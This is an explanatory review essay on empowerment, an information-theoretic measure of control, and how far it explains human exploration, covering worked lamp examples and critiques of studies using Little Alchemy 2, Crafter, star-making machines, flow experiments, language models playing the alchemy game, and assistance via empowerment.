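# Empowerment as a Model of Human Exploration

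## What empowerment is and how it differs from curiosity

Empowerment, in the technical sense, measures how much the choice of action by an agent (an animal, person, robot or program) can determine what happens next. An agent's empowerment is high when it has many actions with distinct, predictable results, and zero when nothing it does makes a difference it can perceive. Computer scientists devised the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose goal for simple artificial creatures. Cognitive scientists later borrowed it to explain why adults and children explore, tinker and play when nobody rewards them. Psychologists call the drive to do something without outside reward intrinsic motivation, and most of their other formal accounts of it are versions of curiosity. Some AI researchers have also proposed assistants that aim to raise a person's empowerment, on the theory that more control helps with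 whatever the person wants.

### Where the idea came from

Designers of adaptive systems usually have to write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, for every task. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) looks for a single function that would serve any creature. It takes hints from examples in nature and games, and in each one the better situation is the one with more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and so reach more places. High rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough in strategy when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

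Counting options is too crude, though, because many actions may have the same result. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), a companion paper by the same three researchers, describes an agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result. That agent has no control, so it has less than an agent with only two actions that can reliably bring about either of two results it can tell apart.

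One reason psychologists took up empowerment is that their standard experiments left no room for it. Most laboratory research on exploration uses multi-armed bandits, tasks named after slot machines. Participants choose repeatedly among a few options with unknown rewards and try to earn as much as possible. Bandits are good for studying when people try something new and when they stick with what has worked, but choosing an option never makes new ones available. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) argues that a drive for empowerment cannot easily show up in such a task, because nothing participants do changes how much influence they will have later. The study instead used records of people playing the online game Little Alchemy 2. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi,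 Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader criticism that most exploration experiments let participants reach a reward in one or two actions, whereas goals in life take many steps with no sign of progress along the way. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a child learning to walk, who gets no reward from most individual steps but eventually can reach places that were inaccessible before.

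### The definition

Empowerment uses two ideas from information theory, mutual information and channel capacity. Mutual information is the amount, measured in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely options has three, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the option. Channel capacity is the most mutual information there can be between a channel's input and output, across all ways of choosing the inputs. Engineers use it to rate noisy communication lines. In empowerment, the agent's action is the input, the world is the channel, and the state that follows is the output.

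Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, give the usual formula for the empowerment E of a state s:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

Here A is the action and S′ is the state one step later. I(S′; A | s) is the mutual information between the two when the agent starts from s. The distribution p(a) gives the probability of choosing each action, and "max" means taking the highest mutual information over all such distributions. The 2005 papers used the agent's sensor readings in place of S′, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not add to its empowerment.

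Mutual information can also be calculated as the uncertainty about the next state when the action is unknown, minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. This makes small cases easy to work out by hand.

Suppose someone flips a lamp's two-way switch up or down with equal probability. An observer who can't see the hand has one bit of uncertainty about the lamp, while one who can see it has none, so the switch gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of empowerment. A dial with eight reliable brightness levels gives 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the dial breaks and the lamp lands on a random level wherever the dial is turned, the brightness varies as much as before, but seeing the hand no longer helps, so empowerment falls to 3 − 3 = 0. If a two-way switch does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time, seeing the hand leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and empowerment is about 0.53 bits. This failure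 rate removes nearly half the control because the user never knows which flips will fail.

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment depends on what someone could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who owns the reliable dial and always leaves it at level five produces no mutual information, yet has 3 bits of empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress this point in an introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment*. An agent that seeks empowerment heads for states where it could do many things, but it need not do them once there.

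To measure empowerment over several steps, one replaces the single action with a sequence of n actions and S′ with the state at the end of the sequence. When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states. Klyubin and colleagues calculated this for an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. They then added a box. An immovable box blocks some routes, so empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere.

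### How it differs from curiosity

The same lamp separates empowerment from the three measures that researchers most often set beside it.

Uncertainty-guided exploration means preferring the options one has tried least. Brändle and colleagues score an option as √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of trials so far and t is the number of times the person has chosen that option. An option never chosen scores five times as high as one chosen 24 times. The score depends only on these counts, so a working dial and a broken one score the same if the person has turned them equally often.

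Information gain is how much an agent learns about its environment from an experience. Lidayan and colleagues approximate it by counting how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first try adds log 2 to the total, and the tenth adds only log 1.1. An agent learns a lot from the reliable dial the first time it goes through the eight levels and almost nothing afterwards, but the dial's empowerment is still 3 bits.

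The entropy of visited states measures how widely and evenly an agent's experience is spread over the possible states. The broken dial scores very high on this measure because it takes the lamp through all eight levels, even though nobody controls the level.

| Control on the lamp | Empowerment | Entropy of visited states, with even use | Information left to gain after long use |
|---|---|---|---|
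| Two-way switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | almost none |
| Reliable eight-level dial | 3 bits | 3 bits | almost none |
| Dial that lands at random | 0 bits | 3 bits | almost none |
| Switch that works 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | almost none |

The broken dial is an example of the noisy TV problem, in which a maze contains a television that switches to a random channel whenever an agent presses a button. If the agent's reward is its own surprise, it may keep pressing the button forever, because practice never makes the next channel predictable. The button adds little empowerment, because the agent can control whether the channel changes, which is worth at most one bit, but not which channel comes on.

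Researchers differ on which systems have this problem. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, call it a classic failure of systems that seek information gain. Modirshanechi and colleagues say that such systems eventually stop seeking out noise, while systems that seek novelty or surprise stay drawn to it. I think the second account is right for an ideal learner, which eventually learns that the channels are random and then has nothing more to learn from them.

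Practical systems often use prediction error as a substitute for information gain, but the error never goes away when some of the input is random. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding improvement in prediction instead, and describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

People are prone to it too. Modirshanechi and colleagues built a maze of 61 pictures in which one action led off the main path into a set of 50 pictures that followed one another at random. Participants had to find a goal five times and knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Those whose first goal paid only 2 francs searched just as long in the last round as in the second. They kept going back to the random part, although in principle they could have worked out its structure and stopped. Some who had already found the 4-franc goal went back as well. A simulated agent that seeks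 novelty reproduced the pattern.

The lamp calculation also works for this maze. At an ordinary picture on the path, three actions lead to three different places, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At a random picture, one action reliably leads out and the other two are interchangeable, which gives 1 bit. One-step empowerment is therefore higher on the path, yet many participants left it. They were looking for money, and the researchers were not testing empowerment, but the result makes it hard to believe that empowerment fully explains human exploration.

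### Whether empowerment makes an agent explore

Salge and colleagues write that empowerment is not designed for exploration. It identifies good states once an agent knows how its surroundings respond to its actions. An agent that has high empowerment where it is, and knows little about anywhere else, has no reason on this measure to explore. They call empowerment a complement to curiosity.

Mantiuk and colleagues saw this in a simulation. Their grid contained walls, fatal lava, and ice on which the agent slid unpredictably. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died. An agent rewarded only for information gain discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava while trying to predict the ice. Adding the two rewards worked better than using either alone. The agent explored most of the grid and kept off the ice once it had recognised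 the ice as uncontrollable.

Pursuing control should also push an agent to learn, because it needs an accurate model of the world to control its future. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, using an empowerment-like reward. The reward was the difference between the prediction losses of two networks, only one of which had access to the agent's action. In a world of three connected rooms, their agent took about 670,000 frames on average to master the task. A curiosity-driven agent took 330,000, and an agent with neither reward took 6.7 million, counting each failed run as ten million. In a corridor with a hidden key, the agent with the empowerment-like reward did better than both others, but in a third world, with a locked door, the reward gave no clear advantage. This evidence is suggestive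 at best, because the reward tracks empowerment only under three assumptions and the agents were also rewarded for finishing the task.

Yiu and colleagues, who tested children and adults on toy machines, similarly argue that better causal knowledge gives people more control and that seeking control improves their causal knowledge. Whether empowerment can guide exploration depends largely on what the agent knows at the start. If it assumes that every untried action has random results, it will see no value in an unfamiliar dial. People seldom assume this. They can often guess that a tool they have never seen will open up more possibilities than a pebble would, and such guesses could allow empowerment to guide their exploration.

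### Having it, seeking it, wanting it

The claim that people maximise empowerment can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A person may have high empowerment without seeking it. Lidayan and colleagues found that adults and children reached high empowerment in an open-world game with no incentive to do so. But a player who wanders widely or collects tools for fun will also end up with high empowerment.

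A person may act as if seeking empowerment, choosing the more empowering option when other things are equal. Salge and colleagues propose this hypothesis for living things. They also mention a stronger version, in which the organism actually computes its empowerment, but they decline to defend it for biology. Behaviour alone would not establish the stronger version, since, as Klyubin and colleagues observe, an agent that evolution has selected for empowerment need not know anything about it. To test even the weaker version, an experimenter has to offer options that differ in empowerment but match in novelty, payoff and chance of success.

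A person may instead want empowerment for its own sake. A steady preference for the eight-level dial does not show this, because control is nearly always useful later. Klyubin and colleagues treat control as a means when they recommend money, status and power to anyone who does not know what to do. Salge and colleagues likewise describe empowerment as a measurable proxy that an organism pursues in place of evolutionary fitness. A better test would tell the person that the lamp's brightness will never matter, then offer a choice between the reliable dial and one that lands at random on the same eight levels. Both dials would offer the same variety and be equally useful, so only a desire for control itself would favour the reliable one.

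## The Little Alchemy study

Brändle and colleagues used Little Alchemy 2, a game Jakub Koziol released in 2017, because they needed a setting in which one choice could change what a person could do later. Players start with four elements (earth, fire, water and air) and combine them two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, lava and sea make primordial soup, and some steps later life and clay make a human. Players keep every element they create, so a discovery can add to what they can make next. The game has 720 elements, including glass, energy, cookie dough and Frankenstein's Monster. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs work, or about one in 75.

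With Koziol's help, the researchers obtained three weeks of records from June 2019. These cover 29,493 unpaid players who began playing in that period and tried 4.69 million combinations, not counting repeats. The average player made 158 attempts and found 51 elements, but 563 players made more than 1,000 attempts, and nine found all 720 elements.

### How the study scores a combination

An element's empowerment value is the number of distinct elements it can help create in combination with others. Human has a value of 83 because it helps create hacker, ninja, love and 80 others, while alien has a value of 1 because it helps create only UFO. A combination takes the value of the element it produces, so combining life and clay to make human scores 83, and combining life and space to make alien scores 1.

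This count captures how an element opens up options, but it is not channel capacity. Every pair in the game has one fixed result, so a player's one-step empowerment in bits would be the base-2 logarithm of the number of different inventories that could follow the next attempt. With seven new elements within reach, the next attempt has eight possible outcomes, counting failure, which gives 3 bits. An element that brings eight more within reach raises this to 4 bits. For a player who already has 63 within reach, the same element adds only 0.17 bits.

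The study's count does not make this distinction. It also includes combinations with elements the player has not found and results the player already has, so it measures how productive an element is over the whole game. A player who owns all 720 elements can make nothing new and so has zero empowerment under the formal definition, but the element "human" still has a value of 83.

Players don't know the recipes, so the true values cannot describe what they expect. Asking people about every possible pair was not feasible either. The researchers instead built a stand-in for players' intuitions out of two neural networks. Both networks take in word vectors, lists of 300 numbers that represent each element's name according to how Wikipedia articles use the word. One network estimates the chance that a pair will work. The other estimates, for each of the 720 elements, the chance that it will be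 the result. The researchers trained both on parts of the real recipe list and used only the predictions for pairs they had left out of the training. The score for combining A and B is then:

E(A, B) = P(A and B work) × Σ P(the result is i) × E(i)

The sum runs over all 720 elements, and E(i) is element i's empowerment value, which the researchers also estimated from the networks' predictions.

To take invented numbers, suppose one pair has a 60% chance of working and, if it works, an 80% chance of making human and a 20% chance of making alien. Its score is 0.6 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1), or about 40. A second pair that is certain to make alien scores 1. A player seeking empowerment should try the first pair, while one who only wants the next combination to work should try the second.

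The main alternative to this score is uncertainty-guided exploration, which favours the elements a player has used least, regardless of what they could produce. A pair's uncertainty value is the sum of its two elements' values.

### What players did

The more elements a new discovery could lead to, the more likely players were to use it in their next attempt. The regression coefficient (β), which gives the strength and direction of this link, was 0.47 for people and 0.04 for simulated random play. People can evidently tell a productive element from a dead end. This doesn't establish that they care about future options, because a productive element is also more likely to work in the next combination.

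Productive discoveries also kept people playing. The researchers used the results of a player's last two attempts to predict whether the player would continue. High empowerment values made continuing more likely (0.41), while success itself made it less likely (−0.31). Both effects held for anywhere from one to five past attempts. The researchers suggest that players like to "end on a high", and would rather quit soon after finding an element that leads to no further elements than after a run of failures.

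A desire for success alone could explain this result, even though the result seems to count against that idea. Players have plenty of promising things to try after making a human but few after making an alien, so someone who simply enjoys successful combinations would have reason to stay in the first case and leave in the second.

For the main analysis, the researchers compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried at that moment, then tested which scores predicted the real choice. The coefficient was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. The uncertainty figure is less reliable because the method could not fully distinguish uncertainty-guided exploration from random choice.

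Recency had a far larger coefficient, 1.76, so players tended to reuse the elements they had just used. The interface explains part of this, because elements that fail to combine stay in the play area. With recency in the regression, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.40. Lidayan and colleagues later wrote that people in this study "appeared to maximize empowerment", which is too strong, because empowerment was one influence among several and a player who maximised it would not keep returning to the most recent elements.

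### Do players only want combinations to work?

A player could produce much of this pattern without caring about empowerment. A pair that fails creates nothing, so its empowerment value is zero, and nearly all random pairs fail. A player who only wants the next combination to work will therefore choose pairs with much higher empowerment values than random ones. The study's score also includes the chance of success as a multiplier, so it would predict that player's choices well.

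Brändle and colleagues tried to separate the two motives by instead comparing each successful choice with a random pair that also works, and each failed choice with a random pair that also fails. With empowerment values taken from the true recipes, the coefficient was 0.08. It fell to 0.07 when they added uncertainty to the regression and to 0.06 when they added recency.

This result comes entirely from successful choices, because when a choice fails, both pairs in the comparison have a value of zero. Even two pairs that both work may differ in how likely they look to work. If the recipes for productive elements are easier to guess, a player who wants only to succeed would show the same small preference.

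Another analysis controlled for expected success directly. The researchers trained a new network to predict the empowerment values of successful pairs, without multiplying by the chance of success, and entered its output into a regression alongside the predicted chance of success. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.12, and 0.13 with either uncertainty or recency added. This is the better control, but it depends on how accurately the network estimates what players expect. If people judge a pair's chances better than the network does, some of their preference for success can appear as a preference for empowerment.

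Both effects are statistically significant, as expected with 4.69 million attempts, but much smaller than the original 0.38. The figures come from different scores and comparisons, so subtracting one from another would not show how much of the effect success explains. Still, success probably accounts for a good part of the headline result.

Brändle and colleagues concede that a success-only model described play well, and they want to compare it with the empowerment account in other experiments. They also made their abstract more cautious before publication. In the January 2022 preprint, they wrote that players are driven to create objects that empower them. In the published version, they added that players are also trying to produce successful outcomes.

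A cleaner experiment would offer people two combinations that they rate as equally likely to work, one leading to a productive element and the other to a dead end. Even a clear preference for the productive one would not show whether empowerment motivates them. A player who enjoys success and thinks more than one move ahead should also want the "human" element, because it makes many later successes possible.

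### Scrambling the names and pictures

The researchers also built two games with 345 discoverable elements and recipes from the original Little Alchemy. Tiny Alchemy had normal names and pictures. Tiny Pixels had the same recipes, but the researchers shuffled the pixels of each picture and gave the elements meaningless names such as Froint, Nide and Vode. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

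| | Little Alchemy 2 | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 29,493 | 97 | 98 |
| Pay per element discovered | none | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Average attempts | 158 | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 51 | 89 | 28 |
| Immediate use of productive elements (β) | 0.47 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Empowerment in choices (β) | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Uncertainty in choices (β) | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

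Players of Tiny Pixels showed no preference for empowering combinations, but they relied on uncertainty as much as players of Tiny Alchemy did. The two games use the same recipes, so the preference in Tiny Alchemy depends on people recognising the elements and can't be a by-product of how the recipes fit together.

The published abstract goes further and describes the drive for empowerment as "eliminated", which the experiment cannot show. Nobody can guess whether Froint will lead to more elements than Nide, so a player with a strong desire for empowerment could not act on it and would look the same as a player with none. The scrambling also removed the clues people use to guess which pairs will work, so a success-only account predicts the same collapse.

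Players of Tiny Pixels could have learned from experience which elements were productive, but the study's model doesn't include learning, so it would probably have missed this. An experiment could give players this knowledge without restoring the elements' meaning by showing, beside each scrambled element, the number of elements it can help create. If players then chose elements with high numbers, that would mean the scrambling had removed only their knowledge of which elements were productive.

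Tiny Alchemy paid players ten cents an element, so an element that leads to 40 others could be worth up to $4, and anyone trying to earn money should look for productive elements. The experiment therefore confirms the pattern of choices but provides no evidence that the motive is intrinsic. Only the records from the original game, whose players were unpaid, can provide that evidence.

The researchers acknowledge that some players earned money for each new element while others played for free, and they point out that the two groups behaved similarly. But this similarity could also mean that the unpaid players were simply trying to collect elements too. Empowerment would then be a means to a full inventory.

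### Children and adults

In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, Brändle, Kessler and colleagues (2024) found that children playing Little Alchemy were less likely than adults to use an empowerment strategy and relied more on uncertainty. The gap narrowed with age. They report that a follow-up experiment traced the gap to different strategies and ruled out the explanation that children, knowing less about the world, have a poorer sense of which elements will be productive.

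If that is right, knowing which elements are productive is not enough to make a person pursue them. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 study, which used children's play as a prime example of exploration as empowerment. An inborn drive for empowerment should be visible in children, but a habit of planning ahead could well develop with age. The size of the gap is hard to judge, however, because the published abstract gives no ages, sample sizes or coefficients.

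### Language models playing the same game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested five language models on Little Alchemy 2. Each model had 500 attempts, and each prompt contained the rules, the current inventory and the history of earlier attempts. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, found 177 elements on average. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, found 85. GPT-4o found 35, and the larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 found 25 and 9. People found 42 within their first 500 attempts, but this figure is easy to beat because 90% of them stopped sooner.

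Most of the models had empowerment weights close to zero. The o1 model had a larger empowerment weight than people did, and the largest uncertainty weight. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, increased the other models' uncertainty weights but did not change their empowerment weights.

These results come from an early generation of systems. Pan and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2025 and tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and a version of o1 from December 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on newer models. *Connect the Dots* (2026) gives language models an alchemy game with meaningless element names, much like Tiny Pixels, but it assigns them a particular element to make, so the models' choices would reveal little about what they would pursue without a target.

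The weights are also not directly comparable with those in the original study. Pan and colleagues started from the same network scores but raised an element's value after a successful combination and lowered it after a failure, so an element with a good record counts as more empowering. Their regression included trial number, uncertainty and empowerment but not the chance of success, so the success-only objection applies more strongly to their results. A model that was only good at predicting which pairs work could get a high empowerment weight.

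Pan and colleagues also examined the larger Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. A feature in layer 72 tracked the empowerment values (r = 0.55), and switching it off reduced the model's already small empowerment weight. The features that best tracked uncertainty and the model's choices appeared in layers 2 and 1, respectively. The researchers conclude that the model chooses before it has processed empowerment. However, the early choice feature may only reflect how often the model has used each element, which is easy to work out from the prompt, rather than the decision itself.

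The Llama result shows that a system can hold some information about empowerment and make little use of it. Players of Tiny Pixels may have been motivated to seek empowerment but lacked the information to do so.

Skill is enough to explain o1's high weight. Its task was to discover new elements, and favouring productive ones helps with that, just as controlling the centre of the board helps a chess program win. To test for a motive, an experimenter would have to leave out the instruction to find new elements, let the model combine elements freely, and see whether it still favoured the human over the alien.

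## Three other tests: an open-world game, star machines and the feeling of flow

People who play Little Alchemy know that the aim is to find new elements, even when they aren't paid. Three other lines of research use different tasks. One gives players no aim, one lets people choose between machines that differ in how much control they offer, and one measures how absorbed people feel.

### An open-world game

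Lidayan and colleagues used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players walk around a grid, look for food and water, fight monsters and make tools that let them do more. For example, they can use wood to make a pickaxe, then use the pickaxe to mine coal. A player whose character dies starts again with nothing in a new world. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 watched a short video about the controller and then played for up to 20 minutes. Nobody gave them a goal, and the screen showed no score. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300.

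The researchers measured progress by counting achievements, such as finding a drink or making a tool, which the game did not list or reward. They calculated empowerment from each player's own history. A state consisted of what the player was facing and carrying, and any gain in health, food, water or energy since the previous moment. For each state, the researchers counted what had followed each action, ignoring plain movement, and calculated the channel capacity from those counts. They assumed that any action the player had not tried there would have a random result. They then added the capacities of all the states.

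In both age groups, achievement scores rose with this total and with the entropy of visited states, but they rose with information gain only among adults. Lidayan and colleagues write that human performance "appeared to be driven by empowerment" as well as by entropy and information gain.

The way they add up empowerment makes this hard to accept. A state the player has never visited contributes nothing, because every action there counts as random. Once the player has tried one action there, the state contributes close to one bit. That action now looks perfectly reliable while the others still count as random, so an observer could nearly always tell from the next state whether the player had taken it. A player who tries one action in each of 200 states would therefore collect nearly 200 bits without having learned to control much. Achievements also create new states, since every new tool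 changes what the player is carrying. Players who get further will therefore tend to have higher totals, whatever their motives.

The comparison with information gain is also uneven, because the researchers averaged information gain over a player's actions but did not average empowerment. Longer play tends to raise totals but lower averages like this one, because players learn less each time they repeat an action. The result for information gain has changed between versions of the study. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, the 2023 workshop version, reported that human exploration correlated with all three measures. In their 2025 preprint, Lidayan and colleagues found no correlation with information gain, and the 2026 article reports one in adults but not in children.

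Artificial agents in the same game give another reason for doubt. The researchers trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, running each agent for a million steps. The NovelD agents were rewarded for reaching the edge of familiar territory and not for control, yet they ended up with more empowerment than the children. High empowerment can evidently be a by-product of seeking novelty.

Adults outperformed every type of trained agent on all three measures. But the agents started with no experience, while most of the adults had played video games and about half had played Minecraft. The researchers did not train an agent to seek empowerment, because calculating it at this scale takes too much computing power, so it is not yet known whether such an agent would play more like a person than NovelD does.

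Lidayan and colleagues also found that entropy rose quickly during play and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. They suggest that variety may guide early exploration and control later exploration. But the same pattern appeared in every group, including agents whose rewards had nothing to do with control, so it probably reflects the game and how the measures accumulate.

The players' speech suggests another explanation, that they were pursuing goals. Ten children talked to themselves enough for the researchers to analyse their speech. Those who voiced goals more often, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per life (r = 0.80). The sample is too small to be conclusive, and keen players may simply talk more about goals. Still, a child who decides to make a better pickaxe and works towards it will gain empowerment along the way without seeking it.

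### Star machines

Yiu and colleagues gave people a more direct choice. They told 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults that an elf boss wanted them to make stars. Participants then watched three machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. A star dropped into a slot came out in a size that depended on the machine:

- The first machine always produced the same size, whichever slot the star went into.
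- The second produced three sizes at random.
- The third produced a large star from the large slot, a medium star from the medium slot and a small star from the small slot.

Yiu and colleagues describe the first machine as controllable, the second as variable and the third as both. The third has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the other two have none. "Controllable" overstates how much control the first machine gives, because it is reliable but the choice of slot doesn't affect what comes out.

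When the researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked participants to make an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults picked the right slot on the third machine. By guessing alone, a third would have chosen that machine. Most participants also applied the pattern to hats of different sizes. These tasks show that people can recognise control and use it, but they reveal little about motive, because anyone who needs a star of a particular size has a practical reason to want the machine that can make it.

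The last two questions are more informative. When asked which machine they would keep to "work to make new things", 48.75% of children and 75% of adults chose the third. When asked which they would keep if they could simply have more things to play with, 31.25% of children and 59.17% of adults chose it. The paper's test statistics imply that the random machine's share rose from 20% to 35% among children and from about 7% to 20% among adults.

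An intrinsic drive for control should show up most clearly in play, when nothing depends on the result. The drop suggests that much of the preference was practical. It does not rule out an intrinsic drive, because people can enjoy both control and surprise, and surprise may matter more to them in play.

The play question also resembles the earlier test of a reliable dial against a random one, because the second and third machines produce the same three sizes and differ only in control. About three times as many adults chose the third as the second, which is some evidence that adults like control for its own sake. But they had just spent the whole session on tasks for which the third machine was the right answer, and may have kept choosing it because it had worked well. A better version would ask the play question first and let people actually play.

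When choosing a machine to play with, the children split almost evenly among the three. They may have had no preference, or some may have wanted control while others wanted surprise. Some may not have understood the machines, since more than half had failed to make the extra-small star.

Much younger children provide better evidence of an early taste for control. Yiu and colleagues cite experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobile move. In related experiments by John Watson, babies smiled and cooed when their own movements consistently produced an effect, but not when the same effect occurred regardless of what they did. The mobile had no practical use for the babies, so they seem to have enjoyed the connection between their actions and the result. But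 they may have enjoyed discovering that connection, as a curious learner would, rather than the control it gave them.

In Study 2, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. One controlled the brightness of the stars while their size varied at random, and the other controlled size while brightness varied at random. To make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the machine that controlled size. To make brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. Both machines have the same empowerment, because each gives reliable control over three levels of one feature, so empowerment cannot explain why people switched to the machine that controlled the feature they needed for the task.

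### Representational empowerment

Two papers apply empowerment to a learner's own knowledge. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) proposed representational empowerment, which measures how well an agent can steer changes to what it knows. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 70 people who had to work out how flasks of different temperature, colour and weight affected one another. At each step, participants chose which property of which flask to change and whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but contained more noise.

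Representational empowerment best predicted how much detail people chose, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask they changed. This is useful because the researchers compared both measures with information gain on the same choices. But it does not show an intrinsic drive, because someone who only wanted to do well on the test at the end of each task would make much the same choices. Participants had to bring flasks to target values in that test, and the researchers scored a level of detail by the goals it would help a person reach.

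### The feeling of flow

Flow is the feeling of being absorbed in what one is doing. In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) propose that flow increases with I(M;E), the mutual information between a means M and an end E. The means is something a person brings about in pursuit of a goal, such as hitting or missing a bullseye. The end is the outcome, such as winning or not winning a prize. I(M;E) is high when E is very uncertain beforehand and learning the value of M resolves that uncertainty.

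The theory borrows from empowerment but differs in two important ways. Empowerment starts from an action the person can choose, whereas M is the result of an action and may depend largely on luck. Empowerment also takes the maximum over all the ways a person could act, whereas I(M;E) uses the odds as the player sees them. A slot machine, one of the researchers' examples, has a high I(M;E) because the symbols on the reels show exactly what the player has won. But once the player has pulled the lever, their empowerment over the payout is zero, because nothing they do affects the symbols.

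Most of the experiments used a tile game, in which players try to press the space bar before a grey tile disappears. Hitting the tile raises the chance of a ten-cent jackpot. The researchers set the hit rate by showing each tile for either 750 milliseconds, which is easily long enough, or 250, which is almost always too short. Players did not know this, but they were told the chance of a jackpot after a hit and after a miss. If players hit half the tiles, and win 90% of the time after a hit and 10% after a miss, I(M;E) is 0.53 bits, the same as for the lamp switch that fails one time in ten.

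In the first two experiments, 614 people each played two versions of the game and rated how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive each was. These ratings rose with I(M;E). Participants in the second experiment also tended to say they would rather replay the version with the higher I(M;E), although their enjoyment ratings did not rise significantly.

I(M;E) and empowerment can move in opposite directions in this game. Suppose a hit always wins and a miss never does. When the hit rate rises from 50% to 80%, I(M;E) falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits because the outcome is easier to guess. But empowerment rises from 0.32 to 0.62 bits, because the player's choice is whether to press the bar, and pressing now wins more reliably. Across all the odds the researchers used, estimated flow correlated strongly with I(M;E) (r = 0.88).

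A third experiment varied I(M;E) while keeping empowerment the same. Players hit half the tiles, and every hit won the jackpot. A miss cost nothing in the neutral game and two cents in the punish game. In the mixture game, a miss was equally likely to cost nothing or two cents, and the tile's colour showed which. The mixture game therefore had three outcomes, with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, so its I(M;E) was 1.5 bits. The other games had two equally likely outcomes, so their I(M;E) was 1 bit.

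Players reported more flow in the mixture game than in the other two, which they rated about the same. The extra half bit came entirely from chance, since players could not influence whether a miss would cost them money. Their ratings of how much control they felt did not explain the result either.

Taking part does seem to matter. In a fourth experiment, some of the 941 participants played the tile game and others only watched it. Flow rose with mutual information among the players but not among the observers.

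The last experiment used two hand games against a computer that chose at random. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a player is equally likely to win, lose or draw, and the two hands together determine the result, so I(M;E) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In Odds vs. Evens, each side shows one or two fingers, and the winner depends on whether the sum is odd or even. The two results are equally likely, so I(M;E) is 1 bit. The 397 participants found Rock, Paper, Scissors more absorbing and more enjoyable, although its average payout was lower.

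Empowerment over the result is zero in both hand games because the odds are the same whatever the player picks. People can therefore become absorbed in a game without any control over who wins. The players may still have felt some control, since people often think they can outguess an opponent in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

The hand games are weaker evidence for the theory. In both of them, and in all three games of the third experiment, the means fully determines the end, so I(M;E) equals the entropy of the outcomes. People might find a game more absorbing only because it has more possible results. The first two experiments provide some evidence against this explanation, because they varied how closely hits were tied to jackpots, and flow was higher when the tie was closer.

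Later papers have described this work as evidence about empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues write that Melnikoff and colleagues "found that adults maximized empowerment", which goes well beyond what the experiments showed. The researchers set the odds in the tile game, and no strategy in the hand games could have raised empowerment above zero. Participants reported how absorbed they felt, and they felt more absorbed when more was left to chance.

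## Does empowering people give them what they want?

An assistant that isn't told what someone wants usually has to guess from what the person does, and it may guess wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), proposed raising the person's empowerment instead. In their example, a robot operates four doors, and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses goals guesses B and opens only that door, while a robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D wouldn't give the person more options, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

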